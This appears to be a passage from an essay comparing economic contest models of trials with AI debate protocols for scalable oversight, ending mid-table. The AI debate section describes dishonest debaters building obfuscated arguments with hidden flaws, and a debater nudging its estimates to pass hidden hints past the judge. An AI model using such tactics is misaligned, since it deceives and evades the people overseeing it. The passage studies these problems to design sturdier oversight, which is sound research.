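Whether the ratio form or the difference form suits a trial or debate depends on how the judge treats a side that says little. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form fits near-ideal conditions, such as an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form fits fights in which the loser has somewhere to hide or the winner gets tired. A judge who reads the documents for herself may give a silent party a fair chance, which is closer to the difference form. The claim that advocates use the most resources when they are equally matched is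 therefore less general than it appears in the simplest model.

### What people spend in the laboratory

Researchers have compared the predictions with real spending in laboratory contests. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, surveyed 30 studies of Tullock's simplest contest with symmetric players. Players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%, and in some studies the average player lost money.

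For trials and two-sided debates the median is misleading, because overspending grows with the number of contestants. In one experiment it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Sheremeta's statistical estimate is about 22% for two players who each start with as much money as the prize is worth. If two equal players should together spend half the prize's value, overspending by 22% to 30% means they spend 61% to 65% of it.

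Part of the excess comes from mistakes. Sheremeta describes an experiment with four players and an equilibrium bid of 22.5. Players who could bid up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, while players who could bid no more than 40 bid 21.0. We would expect this if some players were choosing almost at random, since a higher limit leaves more room for high bids. Some people also like winning for its own sake. When experimenters offered a prize of zero and told players they would have to pay their bids, more than 40% still bid something, and those who bid more tended to do the same when the prize was money.

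These experiments support the prediction that spending peaks at parity. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that weaker players put in less effort against stronger ones, and that total effort falls as the players become less equal. Effort also falls when chance plays a larger part in the outcome. These results support the sceptics' claim about cost, but they cannot support the claim about accuracy, because the players have no case to argue and neither of them is right.

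### What the spending might buy

Janusz Ordover and Phillip Weitzman answered Tullock's article in *On the Efficient Organization of Trials: A Comment* (1977). They quote the argument that the opposing party is "indispensable in the judicial process" because setting the two claims side by side is the best and easiest way for a judge to see the whole truth. Zywicki traces the dispute to Tullock's assumption that the truth is already there, with one side trying to reveal it and the other trying to hide it. If someone first has to discover the truth, some of the spending that looks like an arms race pays for finding it.

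An investigating judge may also search too little. She works within a budget taxpayers set in advance, and because nobody else gathers evidence, an appeal court may find it hard to tell whether she stopped too soon. Rival parties set their own budgets and leave a record of what each offered. Zywicki accepts these points but replies that more facts don't help if they wouldn't change the verdict, and that the most important witnesses and arguments usually turn up early. Since adversarial trials probably cost more, he puts the burden of proof on their defenders and doubts they have met it.

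Comparing the cost of a trial with the sum at stake also leaves out how verdicts affect people who never go to court. Suppose a manufacturer expects a $100,000 claim whether or not it fits a $10,000 safety guard, and is legally at fault only if it leaves the guard off. If verdicts are coin tosses, it expects to pay $50,000 in damages either way and has no financial reason to fit the guard. If the judge is right 64% of the time, it expects to pay $36,000 with the guard and $64,000 without. Fitting the guard now reduces its expected damages by $28,000, which is more than the guard's price, so it fits one. This modest gain in accuracy may prevent an injury, a benefit that the prize $V$ doesn't include.

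Even advocates who pay to slant the evidence can inform a judge. In a model by Winand Emons and Claude Fluet, each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. A judge who cares about both accuracy and cost hears both parties if the fixed cost of testifying is low, one if it is moderate and neither if it is high. In this model, AI advocates that made testifying cheap would strengthen the case for hearing both sides, but in Tullock's contest they would only give the judge more to read.

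The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about effort. In Emons and Fluet's model testimony carries information, while Tullock's formula, $x/(x+y)$, has no term for which side is right. Under that formula, two equal advocates would each win half the time even if one of them had found a signed confession. The formula can show how much effort equality adds if effort reveals nothing, but it cannot show that effort reveals nothing. Economists have also built contest models in which merit counts, and in those the added effort may produce some accuracy.

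## The third view: equality works through the advantage that truth has

The weighted contest formula takes account of who is right if the weights reflect the merits. Let $x$ be the effort of the side that is in fact correct, with a weight of $m$, and $y$ the effort of the side that is wrong, with a weight of 1. The correct side then wins with probability

$$p = \frac{mx}{mx+y}$$

When both advocates make equal effort, the odds are $m$ to 1 in favour of the correct side, so $m$ is the truth advantage expressed as odds. If $m$ is 1, the truth makes no difference and the formula reduces to Tullock's. If $m$ is 3, a correct advocate who works as hard as the opponent wins three times in four.

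### What equality buys and what it costs

With a prize of $V$ and unit costs of $c_1$ for the correct side and $c_2$ for the other, the two conditions from Tullock's contest become

$$\frac{my}{(mx+y)^2}V = c_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{mx}{(mx+y)^2}V = c_2$$

As in the contest without merit, the two sides spend the same amount, so $c_1x = c_2y$. If their unit costs are also equal, so are their efforts. The efforts then cancel out of the formula for $p$, and accuracy is

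$$\frac{m}{1+m}$$

however much the two sides spend. Each of them spends $p(1-p)V$. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation*, solve a more general version and find, as Katz did, that spending peaks when the advantages on the two sides balance.

Suppose $m$ is 3 and $100,000 is at stake. Two equal advocates give an accuracy of 75% and together spend 37.5% of the prize. For equal advocates, this holds whether or not they know which of them is right, because an extra page is worth the same to both. Now suppose one side is four times as efficient as the other and is right half the time.

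| | Correct side wins | Each side spends | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal advocates | 75% | $18,750 | $37,500 |
| Correct side four times as efficient | 92.3% | $7,100 | $14,200 |
| Wrong side four times as efficient | 42.9% | $24,500 | $49,000 |
| Average of the two unequal cases | 67.6% | $15,800 | $31,600 |

Both earlier views are partly right. Equality raises accuracy by about seven percentage points, as the optimists expect, and adds about $5,900 to the cost, as the sceptics expect. But these averages combine two opposite effects. Where the wrong side was stronger, equality corrects many verdicts and saves $11,500, because the correct side no longer has to argue against a stronger opponent. Where the correct side was stronger, equality makes the verdict less reliable and adds $23,300 to the cost.

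At these prices, equality costs about $80,000 for each wrong verdict it prevents, so whether it is worth paying for depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, suggests minimizing the harm from wrong verdicts plus the cost of avoiding them. For simplicity, he sets the harm of a wrong verdict equal to the amount at stake, though he calls this assumption arbitrary. By that measure, equal advocates are narrowly better than unequal ones.

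Tullock's coin is better than either. It costs nothing and gets half the cases wrong, so the expected harm is $50,000. Equal advocates cost $37,500 and leave $25,000 of expected harm. They are better than the coin only if a wrong verdict does more than $150,000 of harm, or if $m$ is above about 4.2. The harm may well be that large, since verdicts also affect how people behave outside court, but a truth advantage does not by itself justify the expense of a trial.

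On the Elo scale, a truth advantage of 3 is about 191 points and a fourfold edge in efficiency is about 241. The stronger side therefore leads by 432 points when it is right and by 50 when it is wrong. Adding Elo points is the same as multiplying odds, so the earlier calculations in Elo points relied on the same assumption as this contest, that merit multiplies effort.

### When equality does not help

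If $m$ is below 1, the correct side is harder to argue, and the judge is less accurate with equal advocates than with unequal ones. When $m$ is one third, the judge reaches the truth 25% of the time with equal advocates, and 32% of the time when one advocate is four times as strong as the other and equally likely to argue either side. Accuracy is higher in the second case because the correct side sometimes gets the stronger advocate, who can make up for the disadvantage.

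Such cases occur. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, mention people made ill by asbestos, who may be telling the truth about the cause but find it very hard to prove. A demanding standard of proof can have the same effect. In one of Guerra and colleagues' examples, a plaintiff with a strong claim who must meet a standard like that of a criminal trial wins only 25% of the time against an equally efficient defendant.

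The same standard protects defendants who deserve to win, so $m$ can be low when the plaintiff is right and high when the defendant is. Suppose $m$ would otherwise be 3, but the judge gives every defendant's argument triple weight. Deserving plaintiffs then win 50% of the time and deserving defendants 90%. If each side is right equally often, accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. The verdicts are the same as if every defendant had hired a lawyer three times as efficient, so the contest is unequal even when the lawyers are equally capable.

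Parity also loses its appeal if the stronger side is usually right. In the example, the mismatch gives the more accurate verdicts once the stronger side is right more than 65% of the time. For an efficiency ratio of $k$, the break-even point is

$$\frac{mk+1}{(m+1)(k+1)}$$

When $m$ is 3, a twofold edge is worth keeping if the stronger advocate argues for the truth more than 58% of the time, and a tenfold edge if it does so more than 70% of the time. This threshold never exceeds 75%, the accuracy of equal advocates. A small edge is therefore worth keeping even if it is only weakly linked to the truth, although it then improves accuracy very little.

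Such a link might arise if some lawyers took only strong cases. Posner points out that merely hiring one would then be a cheap and reliable signal of a good case, but he doubts that many lawyers do this.

As in the earlier Elo calculations, making both sides stronger raises accuracy only if the truth advantage also grows. If better advocates raise $m$ from 3 to 9, accuracy rises to 90% and total spending falls to $18,000, because the side that is wrong has less to gain from fighting. If they get better at defending falsehoods and $m$ falls to 1, accuracy drops to 50% and spending rises to $50,000. A larger truth advantage would therefore make contests cheaper as well as more accurate, at least where the parties choose how much to spend.

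### Merit in the published models

Economists have put merit into the formula in several ways. Hirshleifer and Osborne use the defendant's true degree of fault, $F$, from 0 to 1. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write this version with the plaintiff's effort multiplied by $F$ and the defendant's by $1-F$. A fault of 0.75 therefore gives the plaintiff an $m$ of $0.75/0.25 = 3$.

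Hirshleifer and Osborne call an outcome just if the plaintiff's relative success equals the defendant's fault. With equal advocates and a fault of 0.75, the plaintiff's success is 0.75, so the outcome is perfectly just in this sense. If a defendant who was three quarters responsible for an accident pays three quarters of the damages, the judgment is correct. But if the judge must decide whether the defendant signed a contract, a 75% chance of the right verdict means an error rate of 25%, as in the running example.

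When the judge must divide responsibility, a mismatch between advocates can't be better than parity, even if stronger advocates are usually right. If the plaintiff's correct share is 75%, a fourfold edge moves the judge's figure to 92% or 43%, depending on which side has the stronger advocate.

Hirshleifer and Osborne conclude that both justice and low cost depend on how decisive effort is relative to fault. This can be modeled with an exponent on effort, as in the previous section. When the exponent is one half, a fourfold edge counts only as a twofold one, and average accuracy with unequal advocates rises from 67.6% to 72.9%. Equal advocates still give 75% but use half as much effort. Equality is therefore less necessary when the judge is harder to sway by effort.

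In 1999, Farmer and Pecorino instead put merit on an open-ended scale. Their formula, which Guerra and colleagues restate, is $m = e^M$, where the merits $M$ are positive when they favour the plaintiff and negative when they favour the defendant. An $M$ of about 1.1 gives an $m$ of 3. This is the Elo scale in different units, and one unit of $M$ equals about 174 Elo points.

Skaperdas and Vaidya derive a similar formula from the way a judge might reason. Each side spends money to produce evidence, and the correct side gets stronger evidence for the same money. The judge takes the evidence at face value, compares the strength of the two sides' evidence as a ratio, and updates her prior belief by Bayes' rule. They chose a ratio partly because experiments on perception suggest that people judge brightness and loudness by ratios. If both sides spend the same amount and the correct side's evidence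 is three times as strong, a judge who starts undecided ends up 75% confident in the correct side.

The judge still has to turn her confidence into a verdict. Skaperdas and Vaidya get the merit-weighted formula if she decides at random in proportion to her confidence, so that 75% confidence in the correct side gives a 75% chance of the correct verdict. They also get it if she always picks the likelier side but the advocates are quite unsure of her prior belief. If she always picks the likelier side and the advocates know her prior belief, the contest works differently.

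Osório and Luppi's own model departs further from the rest. They treat part of every argument as unsound, and the opponent can use that part. If a fraction $a$ of the correct side's argument is sound and a fraction $b$ of the wrong side's, both above one half, the correct side wins with probability

$$p = \frac{ax+(1-b)y}{x+y}$$

Even unlimited effort cannot raise this chance above $a$ or lower it below $1-b$. With $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.6, equal advocates give an accuracy of 65%. Equal advocates can never reach 75% in this model, because that would require the correct side's argument to be flawless and the wrong side's argument to help both sides equally.

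Better arguments also raise spending here. If the wrong side's argument becomes as sound as the correct side's, with $b$ rising from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy falls to 50% and total spending in the $100,000 case rises from $25,000 to $40,000. If the correct side's argument improves, accuracy and spending both rise. But in the merit-weighted contest, spending falls as $m$ rises above 1.

### Why the truth might be cheaper to argue

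None of these formulas explains why a correct advocate should have an advantage. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) offer the reason that the true side finds favourable evidence more easily. As Botelho (2001) describes their model in *Strategic behavior at trial*, evidence comes from flipping a biased coin whose chance of heads is the defendant's liability. Both parties know this chance. The plaintiff reports only heads and the defendant only tails, and the jury naively treats what it sees as a random sample.

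Suppose that the coin lands heads three times in four and each flip costs $1,000. The plaintiff needs 1.33 flips on average to get a head, which costs $1,333, and the defendant needs four to get a tail, which costs $4,000. Favourable evidence costs the plaintiff a third as much, so $m$ is 3. With $100,000 at stake, each side spends $18,750, as before, and buys about 19 flips. The jury sees about 14 heads and 5 tails and correctly estimates the liability at 75%. Each side hides the flips that hurt it, but this doesn't distort the proportions because both sides flip the coin equally often.

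More surprisingly, the jury reaches the right answer even if it starts out biased. Suppose the jurors begin as if they had already seen two tails. The defendant then buys about three tails instead of five, saving $8,000, and the jury's estimate is still 75%. But if the bias were worth more than five tails, the defendant would present nothing and the jury's estimate would be too low. Froeb and Kobayashi therefore require that both litigants choose to produce evidence.

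Farmer and Pecorino replied in 2000 that the result depends on the form of the bias. Botelho explains that they let bias multiply the evidence instead of adding to it, and competition then fails to remove the bias. For example, if the jurors count every tail twice, they put the liability at 60%, and no amount of equal searching corrects the error.

Posner expects that in real trials the party with the objectively stronger case can obtain favourable evidence more cheaply. Ideally, he adds, such evidence would be infinitely expensive for the party that deserves to lose, which would make $m$ infinite. Cross-examination moves trials a little in that direction. Critics underrate it because it rarely destroys a witness's credibility in court. But Posner argues that the threat of it keeps lawyers from calling witnesses whom it would discredit, so a false case has fewer usable witnesses than a true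 one.

Posner also explains why the advantage may be small. An adversarial trial resembles a debate, and debaters use rhetoric to persuade listeners of claims the listeners cannot check. He compares this to buying goods whose quality a customer has to take on faith. Seeming credible then helps a speaker, right or wrong. A false expert opinion may cost no more than a true one, and an AI model can write an argument for either side at the same price per word. When the judge cannot check a claim, the advantage has to come from the judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad, or from the opponent's ability to point out the difference.

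Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial decision-making*, study a dispute in which both sides already have all the evidence, so cheaper evidence can't give either side an advantage. Each advocate proposes an interpretation and a corresponding amount of damages. If the judge could rank the interpretations perfectly, both advocates would propose the most likely one, because the opponent could beat any exaggeration with a more plausible claim. If the judge makes mistakes, each advocate gains by exaggerating, because a bold claim wins less often but brings a larger gain when it does.

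Two equally able sides may exaggerate by different amounts. Froeb and colleagues find that the average award is then biased toward the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the judge gets better at comparing interpretations or as the evidence grows. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's remark that people can barely perceive a change in odds from evens to 5 to 4. If two accounts differ by no more than that, a perfect judge still prefers the better one, but for a human judge the truth advantage is at most about 39 Elo points.

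### If merit does not multiply effort

The claim that equality between the advocates makes the judge more accurate depends mostly on the assumption that being right multiplies the effect of an advocate's effort. Suppose instead that being right has the same effect as adding a fixed number of pages. The judge might read neutral records that help the correct side as much as ten pages of argument would. If the correct side writes $x$ pages and the other side writes $y$, the correct side's chance of winning in Tullock's contest is then $(x+10)/(x+10+y)$.

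If a page costs $1,000 and $100,000 is at stake, the wrong side writes 25 pages. The correct side writes only 15, because its ten free pages bring its total to 25. Each side then wins half the time, so being right saves one party $10,000 but doesn't make the verdict more accurate. The same thing happens with Froeb and Kobayashi's biased jury, where the favoured side reduced its effort until its advantage was gone. Competition cancels any advantage that merely adds to a side's effort, which is welcome if the advantage comes from prejudice but not if it comes from being right.

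A rule that fixes the length of each side's argument would prevent the coasting. If both sides had to write exactly ten pages, the correct side would win two-thirds of the time. With 90 pages each, it would win only 53% of the time, because the neutral records would be a small part of what the judge reads. Equally matched advocates who were more capable would then make her less likely to decide correctly, because they would write more.

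Osório and Luppi's formula supports the sceptics in a different way. It can be rewritten as $(1-b)+(a+b-1)\,x/(x+y)$, a guaranteed minimum plus a share in Tullock's contest without merit. A fourfold edge gives the correct side an 80% chance of winning when it is the stronger side and 50% when it is the weaker. The average is 65%, the same as with equal advocates. The truth has an advantage in this model, but making the advocates equal costs $9,000 more without improving accuracy.

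The comparison comes out the other way when the judge always picks the likelier side. Suppose again that the correct side's evidence is three times as strong for the same money, and that both sides know the judge begins undecided. The side with the stronger evidence always wins, so, as in other contests of this kind, each side must keep its spending unpredictable. The wrong side gives up two times in three and otherwise wins half the time, so the judge is right in 83% of cases. If one side is four times as efficient, average accuracy falls to 67%. Spending rises because a strong advocate with a bad case and a weaker one with a good case are almost evenly matched and compete hard.

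The table compares the four contests at a stake of $100,000. When the advocates are unequal, the stronger side is four times as efficient and is right half the time.

| How merit counts | Accuracy, equal advocates | Accuracy, unequal advocates | Total spent, equal | Total spent, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It triples the weight of effort | 75% | 67.6% | $37,500 | $31,600 |
| It triples the strength of evidence, and the stronger evidence always wins | 83% | 67% | $33,300 | $41,700 |
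| It is worth ten free pages | 50% | 50% | $40,000 | $25,800 |
| It makes the argument sounder, as in Osório and Luppi | 65% | 65% | $25,000 | $16,000 |

For the third row, a page costs $1,000 when the advocates are equal, and the stronger side pays $250 when they are not.

Models of costly distortion do not always predict that the two parties spend equally. In another such model, by Emons and Fluet (2009), the arbiter can also decide on his prior beliefs alone, and the two parties never both testify. One party testifies if the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already believed.

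The claim that accuracy stays at $m/(1+m)$ however much effort the advocates make is also open to doubt. It treats extra effort as simply adding weight to each side's case, but separate pieces of evidence can be more informative together than any of them is alone. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four if the plaintiff is right and one time in four if the plaintiff is wrong. Each side flips it a fixed number of times and reports only the flips that help its case. The judge sides with whoever reports more, and tosses a fair coin if they tie. She is right 75% of the time with one flip each, 93% with four each, and 99.9% with 16 each. In this example, equal advocates lead the judge to the truth as their capacity to search grows, even though each flip is no more informative than before.

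This works because every flip is independent and nobody can fake one. Sixteen restatements of the same argument would not improve the judge's accuracy. In a second model by Skaperdas and Vaidya, more capable advocates can make the judge less accurate. Each side finds either one convincing piece of evidence or nothing, and spending more makes success more likely. Suppose the judge sides with the only side that has evidence 90% of the time, and decides at random if both sides have evidence or neither does. If the correct side succeeds 60% of the time and the wrong side 20%, accuracy is 66%. If better advocates raise these chances to 90% and 70%, accuracy falls to 58%, because the wrong side now usually has convincing evidence too.

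An experimenter who knows the right answers can vary the advocates' strength and swap their sides to see which formula fits. If merit multiplies effort, a given edge in skill changes the odds of winning by the same factor whether the stronger advocate is right or wrong. The formulas can be hard to tell apart in practice. If the correct side won 80% of the time with the stronger advocate and 50% with the weaker, the formula in which merit multiplies effort would predict 66.7% accuracy with equal advocates, and Osório and Luppi's formula would predict 65%. Detecting that difference would take several thousand debates.

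## Whether equal computing power is enough in AI debate

In the contest models, somebody has to measure the truth advantage. Theorists of AI debate instead look for rules that make it overwhelming. They treat each debater as a computer program and ask whether the one with the correct answer can always win and how much computing power it needs.

### What two perfect players can settle

Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a program too, one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps she takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, she can settle only questions she can solve within that limit. With an adviser who proposes answers, she can also settle questions whose answers she can check but not find, much as it is easier to check a finished sudoku than to finish one. With two opposed debaters who play perfectly,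 she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include who would win a game of Go that has a limit on the number of turns, and how many prime numbers there are in a range too long to search.

Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The judge has no time to count them. Alice must split her figure into the primes below 500,000 and the primes above. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, and since Alice's must add up to 78,499, at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge, who has only had to check Alice's addition so far, tests whether it is prime. A debate about how many primes have up to 300 digits would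 take about 1,000 rounds, although no computer could ever go through them all.

The debate works only if both players are perfect. An honest Alice must know the exact count for every range Bob picks, and if she is lying, Bob must know which of her two counts is false. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 10^150 steps to count the primes of up to 300 digits, so no real debater could do either. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

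Two equally capable players may both be far from perfect. If Black can win from a given Go position, two perfect players will show the judge that Black wins, but when two evenly matched beginners play from the same position, White may well win.

### Equal knowledge and too little time

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) gave the debaters full knowledge and instead limited how long the judge would listen. In their "feature debate", the two sides take turns revealing facts. Neither lies, because the judge could check. She starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each fact is and updates them correctly, but she doesn't account for the debaters choosing which facts to show her. Each debater wants her final estimate to be close to its own answer.

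If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, the judge reaches the truth, because either debater can reveal all the facts alone. If it depends on even one more fact, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

For example, suppose that a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and that each bolt has a 50% chance of being sound. In fact they all are. Each debater may make five statements. The honest one shows the judge five sound bolts, and the other talks about the paint. The judge puts the chance that the remaining five are all sound at 1 in 32, so she concludes that the bridge is almost certainly unsafe. The debaters had the same knowledge, skill and time, but one needed ten facts to make its case and the other needed none. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. (A judge who read something into silence, as in the disclosure models, would notice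 that nobody had named a bad bolt.)

Other questions are unstable. If flipping any one of ten switches reverses a lamp, a judge who knows the positions of only nine has learned nothing about whether the lamp is on. A debater may also stall by raising an unlikely problem that its opponent needs several turns to rebut.

Debate works better when the evidence comes in independent pieces, like answers to a survey. Each side's best strategy is to present its strongest pieces, and the judge's error comes from the evidence they leave out. Suppose the correct side has 20 pieces of evidence that each double the odds in its favour, and the wrong side has five that each quadruple the odds the other way. A judge who begins undecided gives the correct side a 3% chance after five turns each, 50% after ten and 99.9% after 20. The debaters are equal throughout, so the improvement comes entirely from the extra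 turns.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign that a developer can look for without knowing the right answers. If the result changes a lot when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But the test can miss serious errors. In the bridge example, the judge is wrong even though the order makes no difference.

They also expect a stronger debater to win even when the situation favours its opponent. Making the debaters equally strong removes that source of error but not the others.

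### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters don't know every fact, which creates a harder problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem.

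Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. Someone multiplies two secret primes and publishes the 617-digit product. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find them efficiently. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains an actual factor.

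Bob has run the quick test, so he knows one of Alice's claims is false, but he cannot tell which. If he picks a range, she divides it again. The smaller factor has about 300 digits, so he would have to guess right about 1,000 times in a row to reach it. If he guesses wrong even once, the debate ends on a number that is not a factor, and the judge finds that Alice's last claim is true.

Giving Bob as much computing power as Alice does not help him, because he has to find the factors, while she only has to divide ranges and doesn't know where the flaw is either. A far more powerful Bob could find the factors, but a developer who wanted to give the honest side more power would first have to know which side was honest.

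The judge also can't just take Bob's word that there must be a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same of a sound argument. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. Bob can't say where to look, so the judge checks one step at random and accepts the argument if that step is correct. She accepts every sound argument and all but one in 1,024 of the flawed ones, so her accuracy is barely above 50%. She would have to check half the steps to reach 75%.

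Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring trick would fool a judge in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They worry more about ordinary arguments, where a dishonest debater can pick a sub-claim that would support its answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that sub-claim in the same way, and keeps going. Before long it is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything, and it never needs to know which of its steps was false.

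They conclude that debate can be trusted only when arguments are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws don't make them wrong. Later protocols address both cases.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out every step in a form that a person could check. Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Alice cannot make Bob's job harder by being clever, because the false step is on the page and he can redo each step himself. In the factoring example, she would have to list every possible factor and show that it doesn't divide the number, and she could never finish.

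In this protocol, an honest debater with only enough computing power to write or check the argument can beat an opponent with unlimited power. The protocol aims to make a capability gap harmless instead of matching the debaters. Each side still has to be good enough, as in Agmon's account of lawyers, but here they need not be equal.

Many steps depend on human opinion, and people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI leaves out one study as badly flawed and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree. If the opponent challenges the prediction, human raters vote, and the reviewer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

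Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that the conclusion change by at most $K$ times the largest change in any of the human probabilities. When this holds, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and no Alice defending a false claim wins more than 40% of the time. If each debate reaches the right verdict 60% of the time, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time.

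The number of human judgements depends on $K$ and not on the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol and $K$ equal to 1, settling one challenge still takes roughly 20 million human answers. The theorem shows how this number grows, but a usable version of the protocol would have to require far fewer answers.

The protocol also leaves Alice some freedom unrelated to the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the judge accepts any estimate close enough to the human figure. Alice can therefore push her estimates slightly up or down to hint at something the judge never asked about, and still win. Each hint may carry very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose a check for deviations that persist over many rounds, which reduces this freedom but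 does not remove it.

A more basic limit is that an argument an AI can check quickly may have a human-readable version too long for the AI to write, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. Such cases need a debate that explores only a small part of the argument, as the prime-counting debate does.

### Giving odds on the hidden flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She is rewarded according to how wrong he was, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. Bob's estimates in the next round determine her score, except in the last round, when a human judge decides it.

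Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One does, but neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each range a 25% chance. Alice picks one and bets that 25% is too high. If the answer were then revealed, she would gain 0.25 three times in four and lose 0.75 the other time, for an average of zero. Bob can keep Alice from gaining on average without finding the flaw, as long as he knows as much as she does about where it might be, so a roughly equal opponent may be enough.

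An honest Alice has a different problem, because a dishonest Bob can spread his doubt across many sub-claims. If her conclusion requires 100 sub-claims to be true, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then rejects her conclusion completely, but his 99% estimate for each sub-claim is only one percentage point too low, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting any one estimate.

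The theorem therefore requires the honest Alice's argument to be *stable*. This means that if Bob's estimate for each sub-claim is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$. In the argument with 100 sub-claims, $\rho$ is 100. But suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. Bob would have to lower his estimate for each favourable study by 25 percentage points to reverse that majority, so $\rho$ is only 4. This kind of evidence suits the protocol better than a mathematical proof, where one false step makes the whole proof invalid.

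The two sides need different amounts of computing power. An honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim is guaranteed a positive expected payoff against an estimator of any size. An honest Bob, as the estimator, may need more power than Alice. The ratio of the computing power he needs to hers includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten. A developer can at least give the estimator more power, because she knows in advance which model will have that role, even though she doesn't know which one will be right.

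If the only available argument is unstable, a true claim can lose, but a false one still gains nothing on average. The protocol gives up some usefulness to avoid accepting falsehoods. Its guarantee applies to average performance over many questions, so some verdicts can still be wrong.

A July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the original main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run the procedure they use to construct him, because it requires the true answers at every stage. Training would have to find him some other way.

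### Whether the second debater has to be an equal

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* simplifies Bob's task further and replaces the average guarantee with one for each question. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If no majority does, at most 49 support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding one of her errors, and ten independent picks would catch at least one 95% of the time. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, being wrong about one could overturn her majority, and ten picks might catch that error just 18% of the time. The rules let Bob object that such a claim is too delicate, and Alice then loses at once.

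In a longer debate, Alice breaks down the paper that Bob picked in the same way, and the chance of catching her falls with each level. With five levels and a sensitivity of 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer. About 5,000 debates would give a 99% chance of exposing it. A complete search with 99 sub-claims at each level would have to cover 9.5 billion final claims.

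Each side's best strategy here is to be honest, whatever the opponent does. Bob can catch a more powerful Alice being dishonest without solving any of her sub-problems. The paper also proves that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgements if it can only ask people for answers and cannot model how they reach them.

Bob's part is now so mechanical that the judge could nearly do it herself. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) goes further and presents protocols with a single prover and no opponent. Some of these apply when the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. For arguments this robust, the judge may need a good spot-checking procedure more than a second advocate.

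### How much the judge has to read

Two very capable debaters could produce far more argument than anyone can read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's burden by what it calls debate query complexity, the number of bits (zeros or ones) she must inspect to reach the right verdict.

Suppose answering a question takes a million elementary logical steps, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the number of a step he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for Bob's number and three more to check the step, or 23 bits in all. Doubling the number of steps adds only one bit. In Tullock's contest, the judge had more to read when arguments became easier to produce, but here the extra argument adds almost nothing to what she reads.

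Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for every question debate can efficiently settle, which covers all of PSPACE and slightly more. Alice writes out the judge's own reasoning about the debate, and Bob points to one step of it. A judge who would have needed a trillion steps to reach a verdict now reads about 43 bits. They also prove that the number of bits cannot be much lower. For a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits.

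These figures again assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows exactly how the judge reasons. Nobody knows this about a person or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge would have to read without those assumptions.

### What the judge and the models would have to be like

The theorems make different demands on the debaters, but they all treat the judge as reliable in some respect.

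| Type of debate | What an honest debater needs | What the judge must be like |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE debate | Perfect play | Follows a known rule without error |
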